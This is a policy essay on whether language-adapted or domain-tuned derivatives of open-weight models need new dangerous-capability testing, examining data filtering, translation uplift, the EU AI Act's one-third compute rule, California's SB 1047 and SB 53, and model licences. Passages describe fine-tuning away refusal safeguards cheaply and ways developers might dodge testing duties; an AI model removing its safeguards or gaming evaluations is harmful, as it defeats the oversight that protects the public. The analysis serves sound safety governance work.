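The amount of domain text a model is trained on is a poor guide to its danger. The Japanese model described in *Building Effective Japanese Medical LLMs with an Open Recipe for Domain Adaptation* was trained on 79.6 billion tokens of medical text, about 260 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their biology training. Its sources included clinical guidelines and textbooks for doctors. A few hundred million tokens about making pathogens more dangerous would be more worrying.

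Three kinds of material seem most likely to contribute to severe harm: research on making pathogens or toxic chemicals more harmful, practical know-how that laboratories do not usually publish, and working exploits for unpatched software flaws. A national project would rarely collect these deliberately, but it could acquire them through a large scrape of scientific papers, a chemical company's internal records or a security agency's archive.

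A developer can look for such material before training. In the last-stage data for *Deep Ignorance*, the word list flagged 9.4% of documents, but the classifier then classified almost half of those as harmless, so the filter removed 5.0%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A developer could adapt the method to its own language and subject, then either remove the flagged documents or test the trained model more thoroughly. However, a filter built for biology would not detect hazardous chemistry, and the classifier makes mistakes, so a clean result should not replace testing where the subject is sensitive.

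Cybersecurity is harder to handle this way because ordinary programming training can also improve hacking, as the earlier tests of gpt-oss suggested. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence. A government might add vulnerability reports to help its defenders, and even reports that contain nothing secret could make a model better at attacks. The developer needs to measure hacking ability after training on this kind of data, whatever the data was for.

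### Uplift through a new language

A derivative that adds no hazardous facts can still give uplift to people who got little help from the base model, but the uplift is only the improvement over the best help they already had. In the invented example from the first section, the derivative trained on local news scores 36 on a hazard test in the local language and its base scores 12, an apparent gain of 24 points. If a user could score 30 by translating the questions into English, putting them to the base and translating the answers back, the derivative would add only six points. If another open model already scored 35 in the local language, the derivative would add only one point.

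This is the strongest reply to worries about language adaptation, and for Japanese it is largely convincing. Strong base models and translation programs already handle Japanese well, and people with the equipment and training for a biological attack can often read technical English. The reply is weaker for languages that translation programs handle badly. In the Inuktitut tests described earlier, translating the questions first recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Translation errors would also matter more in a long exchange about a failed experiment, where a wrong quantity or chemical name could ruin the advice.

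There are still few public tests of severe risks in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two open-weight models with prompts in ten languages. The participants produced 6,000 new translated prompts, ran more than 130,000 prompts related to cybersecurity and set 40 practical hacking tasks for AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps with software tools). The exercise shows that national institutes can share this work, but to measure the effect of adaptation, they would have to give the same tests to a base model and its derivative.

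Companies have also begun to consider the problem. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It warns that safety training can be less effective when prompts use less common languages, mix languages or write one language in another's script. Checking whether a model's hazardous answers are correct also requires people who know both the language and the science.

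A useful test would compare three scores on the same questions: the derivative in the new language, the base model in the new language, and the base model with the questions translated into English. If the derivative scores well above the base model in both languages, it gives its users something new. If it scores above the base model in the new language but only matches the base model's English score, it mainly saves users the trouble of translating. That could still matter for someone who would otherwise give up, but it is a weaker reason for a full assessment.

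### Training in tool use

Developers increasingly train models to search the web, write and run programs and work through long tasks, and these skills can make up for missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the relevant paper's summary but would struggle with otherwise. The filtered model was close to guessing without the summary, but when given it, did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

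The researchers add that a person could use the same search tool directly, which limits how much the model contributes. This is a good point about simple facts, but it is less convincing when the model can find dozens of papers, compare them and adapt its plan after a failure, because a novice may lack those skills. National institutes have started to examine this area together. AISI describes a third joint exercise, on AI agents, which included cybersecurity and involved offices from Kenya, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere.

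### When adaptation is a reason to retest

The experimental evidence for retesting is strongest when the new data covers a hazardous subject that the base model knew little about, and weakest for conversation tuning and general text in a language the base model already handled well. The other cases fall in between, and most need a narrower test than the one the base model's developer ran.

| What the adaptation added | Capability test that the evidence supports |
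|---|---|
| Conversation tuning, or general text in a language the base already handled well | None, if a worst-case result for the base covers this kind of training |
| General text in a language the base handled badly | A hazard test in that language, compared with the base used through translation |
| Unfiltered web or scientific text, on a base whose developer filtered its data | Knowledge of the filtered subjects, in both languages |
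| Specialist biology, chemistry or medicine | Hazardous knowledge and practical problem-solving in the same field, compared with the last assessed model in the chain |
| Large amounts of code, or any security data | Hacking tasks, with the usual tools available |
| Tool use or training on long tasks | The tests for the relevant hazards, with the new tools connected |

Refusals need a separate check in every case. For specialist medical data, testing could start with a few hundred questions and stop there if the score matches the base model's. A clearly higher score would justify paying for experts. A project that adds detailed research on pathogens or toxic chemicals should involve experts from the start.

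## The European Union's compute threshold for modified models

In the European Union, the legal duty to test a modified model depends mainly on how much computing power the developer used, whereas in the experiments described so far, the need for a new test depended mainly on the kind of data added. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, holds an organisation responsible for modifying someone else's model only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B took about 1.3%. Under this threshold, the Swallow team has no duties under those rules, and most other developers of language-adapted models probably have none either.

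### How the Act divides duties

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning the organisation that develops the model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Its provider must document the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires testing for dangerous capabilities.

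Under the EU's AI Act, only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risk means large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

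The Act recognises that someone can modify a model into a new one, but does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The Commission's answer is that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, it uses this test:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

| Base model | Modifier uses a third or less | Modifier uses more than a third |
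|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | No provider duties | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, for the change only |
| Systemic risk | No provider duties | Notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the modified model's risks |

For a base model without systemic risk, the modifier needs to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this limit as a way to support innovation.

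If someone modifies a systemic-risk model and crosses the compute threshold, the modified model also counts as a systemic-risk model. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full safety duties. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification. Such a limit would make little sense, because a tester can only measure how dangerous the modified model is as a whole. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran read an earlier draft of the guidelines as requiring a new systemic-risk assessment that went beyond the modification.

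The one-third test applies only when a different organisation modifies the model. If the original provider changes it in any way after the main training run, the Commission treats the result as the same model. If Meta made a Thai version of one of its own systemic-risk models, its continuing duty to assess the model would cover that version, however little compute the training took. A Thai university that did the same training would have no such duty as long as its compute stayed below the one-third threshold.

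### Applying the rule to Swallow

Since Meta and the Swallow team trained the same number of parameters, a third of Meta's compute corresponds to a third of its 15 trillion tokens:

15 trillion ÷ 3 = 5 trillion

The team would have needed 25 times the 200 billion tokens it used. At the speed and price assumed earlier, the training would have cost about $9.5 million instead of $380,000.

Even then, the Act would probably not have required a dangerous-capability test. Meta's original training took an estimated 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding a third brings the total to 8.4 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Swallow team would have needed a copyright policy, a summary of its new data and perhaps some documentation. If the team had instead used the same 5 trillion tokens to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama further, it would have had the full safety duties,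 because that model's original training took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the base developer used, the Commission instead sets a fixed threshold, at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The table applies these rules to several adaptations, counting only their continued pretraining compute. It assumes that the modifier cannot estimate the original compute for any base except Llama. It also assumes that Muse Spark Open has systemic risk and that the smaller bases do not.

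| Adaptation | Added compute (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4% |
| The same model, if Meta's compute were unknown | 8.4 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 252% |
| GPT-OSS Swallow, larger version | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 39% |
| SEA-LION-v4.8, larger version | At most 2.4 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | At most 72% |
| Muse Spark Open, if adapted on 33.5 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.3% |

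Swallow 70B is far below the threshold only because Meta disclosed roughly how many tokens it used. If Meta hadn't, the same training might have made the Swallow team a provider, because the fixed threshold that could then apply is 63 times lower than a third of Meta's estimated compute. The derivative would be no more dangerous in that case. In practice, a modifier can often avoid this outcome by estimating the base model's compute itself, since the Commission accepts any method accurate to within about 30%.

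Compute is harder to count for merged models. When estimating the cumulative compute of a systemic-risk model, a developer must include the training of every set of weights it combined. It is unclear whether a modifier must also count the training of a merged-in model towards the one-third threshold. If so, a merge that takes minutes could cross it. The compute used to train a teacher model for distillation does not count, so a modifier could transfer skills from a much stronger model without getting much closer to the threshold.

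The guidelines' rules on modifiers also do not specify how to treat a chain of derivatives. If one developer adds 20% of the original compute and a second then adds another 20%, neither reaches the one-third threshold, but together they have used 40%. Either could reasonably argue that it is not a provider.

### When the rule reaches a developer outside Europe

A Japanese or Indian developer can be a provider under the Act without an office in Europe if it supplies the model on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. According to the Commission, uploading a model to a public site from which people in the EU can download it counts as placing it on the market.

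Commercial developers such as CyberAgent or T-Bank would therefore find it hard to argue that the Act does not cover a free download. A university group has a better argument, because it may not be supplying the model commercially. When the Commission set the 10^23 figure, it disregarded some smaller models that non-commercial groups had trained for research, reasoning that they did not represent what the Act should cover. This suggests whom the Commission wants to regulate, but it does not exempt universities.

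A developer can also clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The Commission gives the example of a model used internally for work essential to a service that the company provides to others.

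These duties apply to a developer that adapts a model only if it crosses the one-third compute threshold. A developer outside the EU that crosses it must appoint a representative there unless the open-source exemption applies. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Swallow 70B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties have applied to newer models from the start.

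### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their safety duties. It also opened a channel through which companies building on a model can report its provider.

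The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, critics within the EU were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A unit this small will presumably spend most of its time on the largest developers, so a national model is unlikely to attract attention unless someone reports a problem.

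Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes changes the EU made to the Act in 2026. They postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems and ban systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, but do not concern modified models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) set out the one-third rule. They are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

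### What the base developer still owes

When an adapting developer stays below the one-third compute threshold, any remaining duty to consider the derivative falls on the base developer. The Commission justifies new duties above the threshold on the grounds that the base developer cannot reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the base developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones.

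This is a legal version of the coverage argument in the first section, with the budget b set at a third of the original compute. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, that budget would include every model someone could make with up to 5 trillion tokens of any text. No published test comes close to searching that range, and even OpenAI's test of gpt-oss included no additional pretraining.

The detailed commitments are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary set of measures that providers can adopt to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only systemic-risk models. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign.

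Signatories to the Code commit to testing a model with at least as much skill as the attackers in their risk scenarios would have, and the Code suggests fine-tuning as one method. For an open-weight model that a plausible attacker could fine-tune, this commitment amounts to a worst-case fine-tuning test. The Code doesn't specify how much data or compute the test should use, so two signatories could test very different ranges of derivatives.

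Signatories also commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. The gpt-oss experiments showed that this standard is hard to meet for published weights. A signatory that cannot make refusals survive fine-tuning would need to show that the risk is acceptable without them, so releasing weights that are safe only because the model refuses would be hard to justify under the Code.

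The Code focuses less on accidental harm by well-meaning developers than on deliberate attack, but some measures cover it. Signatories must leave a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment. They must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for releasing the model. A base developer could list continued pretraining on pathogen research as one. Developers who adapt the model would benefit from seeing that list, but signatories have to publish only a summary of their report to the AI Office, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

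Signatories commit to monitoring the model after release. The suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums, paying people who find flaws, and supporting community testing. Signatories must also tell downstream modifiers which channels to use for reporting serious incidents. These methods all work for open weights, although a base developer could still miss a derivative that uses a new name in a language its staff do not read.

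The Code is clearer than Meta's framework on whether a derivative can reopen the base model's assessment. Signatories must update their report if a serious incident or near miss involves "a similar model", meaning one with materially similar capabilities, tendencies and uses. Many language-adapted derivatives would fit that definition. Signatories must also update the report if new evidence shows that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. If the invented medical derivative scored 62, above the danger threshold of 60, the base model's developer would almost certainly have to consider that result.

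An update does not require the base developer to test the derivative itself. The developer could withdraw the base model, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

### Models treated as similarly safe

The Code has its own rule for when one model can rely on another's assessment. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold:

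- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The signatory can then skip some measures for that risk, including independent outside testing. The conditions resemble those set out earlier for a derivative of Muse Spark Open. A derivative that refused far fewer requests than its base would normally fail this standard, even if its knowledge had not changed.

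An adapting developer needs this rule only if it has crossed the one-third compute threshold and its base model is a systemic-risk model, and even then it may struggle to use the rule. It must have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models, and into any other model if it has all the information that a full assessment would need. An organisation that downloads Muse Spark Open has the weights but not Meta's training data or unpublished test results, so it would have to argue that it knows enough. Samwald and colleagues allow for such uncertainty by requiring a wider safety margin, which makes a small increase in benchmark scores harder to dismiss.

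The reference model may also have had little testing. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without a full assessment if the signatory knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The makers of a derivative could then show that it is no more dangerous than its base even though nobody has shown that the base is safe. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

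### Why the open-source exemption stops at systemic risk

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data.

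The rationale for the exemption is that open release already provides much of what the paperwork would, since anyone can examine the weights, the architecture and the instructions for use. But publishing these does not show whether the model could help someone build a weapon, so it cannot replace a dangerous-capability test. It also gives attackers the same access as researchers. The Act therefore does not exempt systemic-risk models that are open, and their providers must do both the paperwork and the safety work. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this would affect Meta if it published the weights of a frontier model such as Muse Spark.

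Supporters of open models fairly object that a small company releasing an open model must meet the same safety duties as a large company selling a closed one, although it may earn nothing from the release. Samwald and colleagues reduce this burden somewhat by allowing smaller companies to write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help. Removing the duties would be harder to defend, because a provider that has published its weights cannot later filter answers or ban users.

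The exemption also requires an open licence, and the Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require a further licence above a certain number of users. The "limited commercial terms" of the Muse Model License might therefore disqualify a model even if it had no systemic risk. The law firm Orrick warns in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that a provider could lose the exemption by limiting modification in its contracts, though the Commission allows proportionate safety terms. A base developer that wanted to require retesting by developers who adapt its model would have to word the term carefully.

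### Compute as a measure of change

The Commission chose compute mainly because developers can measure it easily. They know roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, but they can measure a new capability only afterwards. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to check whether the rules cover their models. The one-third rule also spares small projects such as the Chichewa one, whose team would otherwise have needed legal advice before training on 433 million tokens.

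Setting the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute also accounts for differences in model size. Training a large model on a given text takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold now but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

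These are good reasons for using compute to decide who must write a data summary. A modifier that trains a model on trillions more tokens has probably used a lot of copyrighted text, and companies building on the model need to know about it. Compute is much less suitable for deciding who must assess severe risks.

In experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, a thousand harmless examples changed refusals substantially. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, then raised the models' scores on risky biology with 305 million more. A third of the original training would have been about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the biology training used. Connecting a model to a search engine takes no training compute, but it helped gpt-oss on biology tests.

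The rule can also catch harmless changes. A developer that trained on 5 trillion tokens of news and fiction might add a smaller amount of hazardous knowledge than one that used a few hundred million tokens of virology. Both errors occur because compute depends on how much text a developer used, not on what the text was about.

The Commission could reply that the threshold is only indicative and that its guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. It could therefore treat someone who made a small but dangerous modification as a provider, if it decided that the change had significantly altered the systemic risk. This safeguard is useful, but someone would first have to discover the danger. The Commission's FAQ also tells developers that they become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, so few developers who use less will investigate further.

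### Triggers based on capability or purpose

An alternative is to apply the Commission's underlying principle directly and ask whether the modification changed the model's dangerous capabilities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office suggested a similar test in a preliminary document, under which modifying a systemic-risk model would bring new duties only if the change significantly affected that risk.

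Another option is a rule based on the purpose of the modification. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a product can already count as new after important changes that aim to alter its "original performance, purpose or type". A similar rule for models could require a test when a model is adapted for virology or for finding security flaws, regardless of compute.

The table applies each approach to the three derivatives in the first section's invented example, with the added assumption that each derivative took 2% of the compute used to train its base model.

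| Invented derivative | Compute above one third? | Change in capability or refusals? | Sensitive purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation tuning only | No | Yes, if the check includes refusals | No |
| Trained on local news | No | Yes, if the check uses the local language | No |
| Trained on medical papers | No | Yes | Yes |

The difficulty with a capability trigger is that a developer must test a model to find out whether it needs a full assessment. The problem is smaller if developers start with a short test, such as the few hundred questions suggested earlier for medical models, and go further only if the scores differ. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a company might apply the Code and California's law on frontier AI, uses this approach for a developer's own models. The developer runs light tests after each stage of training that follows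 pretraining and after each doubling of effective compute, and does a full assessment after a material change.

A stronger objection is that cheap tests can be wrong. For example, a first check that used only multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the gap between Glimmer and Muse Spark in practical virology. Small developers may also lack anyone qualified to interpret the results, and a developer that wanted to avoid new duties could choose an easy test. A regulator could reduce these problems by supplying the test and the pass mark. The Commission has left room for this. It says it may later use benchmarks to decide which models count as general-purpose, and it is looking for criteria that smaller organisations can apply easily.

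A rule triggered by a model's intended purpose would be easier to apply because the developer knows that purpose before training starts. It would probably have covered the medical model from Preferred Networks. But training for a harmless purpose can still add dangerous capabilities. General programming data can make a model better at hacking, and a project to improve Thai performance could include scientific papers without anyone thinking of it as a science project. Developers could also describe their work vaguely to avoid the rule, while hospitals with no interest in weapons would have to pay for tests.

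The rule would work better if it were based on the training data instead of the stated aim. Developers could search their training text for detailed pathogen research or working exploits, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, and run a hazard test if they found a significant amount. They would still need to check refusals separately.

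## American laws, licences and national institutes as ways to assign retesting

Under the European rule, most language-adapted derivatives remain the base developer's concern. Elsewhere, laws, licences and public programmes suggest that reassessing a derivative could fall to the base developer, the adapting developer, a public institute, or the websites and researchers that track models after release. So far, neither California law nor the licences of the most widely adapted base models require a dangerous-capability test of a language-adapted derivative, and the safety institutes of Japan, India and Singapore do not appear to have published one.

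| Who reassesses | Knowledge of the change | Testing skill | Cost | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Low, since it may never hear of the derivative | High at the largest companies | Low per derivative, if one worst-case test covers many | Can withhold the base, but not someone else's derivative |
| Adapting developer | High | Good for language and refusals, usually poor for weapons | High for a small team | Complete, until it publishes the weights |
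| Public institute | Low, unless the developer shares its data | Potentially the highest, with access to classified expertise | Falls on taxpayers | None, unless a law grants it |
| Model-sharing sites and researchers | Can often identify a parent model, but seldom the added data | Varies widely | Low per model, high for all of them | Can remove a listing, but not existing copies |

### The base developer under SB 1047

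In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of base models legally responsible for derivatives, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties. Below that threshold, the modified copy would have counted as a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have remained responsible for it. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data, so the term included continued pretraining.

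Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B used about 1/360 of that compute threshold. If its base had been a covered model, Meta would have been responsible and the Swallow team would have had no duties. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations under the bill.

Before training began, the base developer would have had to write a testing procedure that examined whether derivatives could pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would not have had to test each derivative as it appeared. The procedure would have had to address "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, removing safeguards, connecting the model to tools and combining it with other software. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model, record the tests in enough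 detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would enable such harm.

This amounted to a legal duty to run something like a worst-case fine-tuning test. The threshold set the compute part of the first section's budget b at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than any language adaptation described so far. But the developer only had to take reasonable care, so it would not have had to search that whole range.

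The bill also addressed the problem that assessments go out of date, which OpenAI's one-off test of gpt-oss left open. The bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to re-evaluate their models' capabilities and safeguards every year and, from 2026, to pay for an independent audit. A yearly review could have revealed that better training methods had made old weights more dangerous, but people would already have had their own copies.

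### Gaps in the bill's coverage

SB 1047's definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described an earlier version that included any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The final text added that the fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap modifications that the original developer was supposed to be responsible for.

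At the speed and price assumed earlier for GPT-OSS Swallow, $10 million buys about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while reaching the compute threshold costs about $125 million. Only copies whose fine-tuning cost fell between $10 million and about $125 million would clearly have been derivatives. Every language adaptation described so far falls below that range. A court might have corrected the mistake by looking at the bill's purpose. Either way, the bill required the base developer's testing procedure to consider fine-tuning of any size.

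A bigger limitation was that few open base models would have been covered. The largest Llama 3.1 model took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the 10^26 minimum. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach the minimum, 26 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning could add a good deal of compute, but the model may well fall below the minimum even though Meta gave its predecessor a High rating.

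### What open-source developers objected to

Opponents of California's SB 1047 thought it unfair to hold a company responsible for what strangers do to its model. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* criticised an early version of the bill, which counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The group, whose members include Meta and IBM, argued that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything", so nearly every model would fail this test. It wanted duties limited to cases where the developer has control.

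Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, in a letter that they doubted a developer acting in good faith could identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected in Fortune (2024) that developers cannot predict every use of their models and would respond defensively.

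This objection is partly right, because nobody could have worked out from OpenAI's test of gpt-oss what training on a medical corpus of 80 billion tokens would add. But it is weaker for lost refusals, which are easy to foresee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that released a dangerous model and relied on those safeguards could hardly claim that it didn't foresee their removal.

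The legislature addressed some of the objections. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries, and required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model under their control. It also weakened enforcement. According to Brookings, the attorney general could have sued only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, so the state would have had little power to stop a release after a bad test result.

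Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source after these changes. Some researchers who work with open models disagreed. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* argues that liability would rightly discourage developers from publishing weights when the risks are "real and unreasonable". Both sides expected the bill to prevent some releases, but they disagreed about whether those releases would be worth having.

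Newsom (2024) gave a different reason in his veto message, writing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. The medical models described earlier support his point. But the veto left such models with no state rule on catastrophic risk, and the law that followed a year later kept the same compute threshold.

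### How SB 53 counts later modifications

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

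California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model themselves. A derivative's maker therefore doesn't inherit the duties just by building on a base model that met the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative compute, which could easily be read to mean that the maker inherits the duties along with the base's total.

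Under SB 53, the same training on the same weights can produce a regulated or an unregulated model, depending on who does it. Suppose Meta trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold, so Meta is a frontier developer. If a Japanese company instead does the same reinforcement learning on Meta's published weights, it has used only a fifth of the threshold and has no duties under SB 53. Meta has no duties for this model either, because it used only 9 × 10^25.

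For models above the threshold, SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must list the languages the model supports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These large developers set their own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, but they must explain them in a published framework. Meta's criteria could therefore determine whether a Thai version of its own frontier model would require a report because of the added language.

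SB 53 does not mention derivatives made by others, but it may still cover them indirectly. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for modification, and a catastrophic risk is one to which the developer's deployment would foreseeably and materially contribute. A large developer publishing weights should therefore consider what others are likely to make from them. SB 53 does not specify a test for this, and SB 1047 required much more detail.

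SB 53 has a narrower exclusion than SB 1047 for harm from information that people can already find elsewhere. Under SB 1047, the other source could be any open model too small to be covered, whereas SB 53 requires a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a hazardous answer under SB 53 on the grounds that Kimi K3 gives the same one, an argument that weakened several of the assessments described earlier.

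California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of SB 53, and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not require approval before release. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

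Congress might replace these rules first. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a House bill that would set uniform national standards for audits and risk assessments, aimed at the largest developers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would go further by imposing a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Blocking a base model before release would prevent every derivative of it, which testing a single derivative could not do.

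### What licences ask of the adapting developer

The developer that adapts a model is the only party that knows exactly what data it added, and it can delay releasing its version until testers have examined it. A licence could require this delay. The licences of the most widely adapted base models either restrict what people may do with the model or impose almost no conditions, but they do not require a new safety test.

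| Licence | New safety test required? | Restrictions on use | What the base developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Community License | No | Yes, including a ban on weapons development | End the licence and sue |
| Google's terms for Gemma 3 | No | Yes, and anyone who passes the model on must pass them on too | Restrict use, end the licence and sue |
| Apache 2.0, used for gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer | No | None | Sue over missing notices, but not over harmful use |

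Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 comes closest to addressing language adaptation. It lists eight supported languages, not including Japanese, and allows developers to fine-tune the model for others if they follow the licence. Those developers are then responsible for its safe use in the new language. Like Meta's card for Glimmer, the card also tells developers to carry out safety testing suited to their application. This is advice, and a developer that ignored it could still publish its model.

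Llama's use policy requires developers to tell users about any known dangers of their system. But a developer that has run no tests knows of few dangers, so the rule requires less disclosure from careless developers than from careful ones.

The Llama 3.1 licence has a more useful term, which requires anyone who distributes a model built from Llama 3.1 to put "Llama" at the start of its name. This is why the Japanese model is called Llama 3.1 Swallow. Google's definition of a Gemma derivative is broader and includes models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like it. Apache 2.0 only requires developers to keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed, which shows that someone altered the weights but not whether they trained the model on Thai text or on virology.

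Normally only the base developer can enforce its licence, because a ministry or citizen has no contract with the adapting developer. The base developer may not want to sue a university on another continent for using its model. Even explicit bans are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese users adapted Llama for military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

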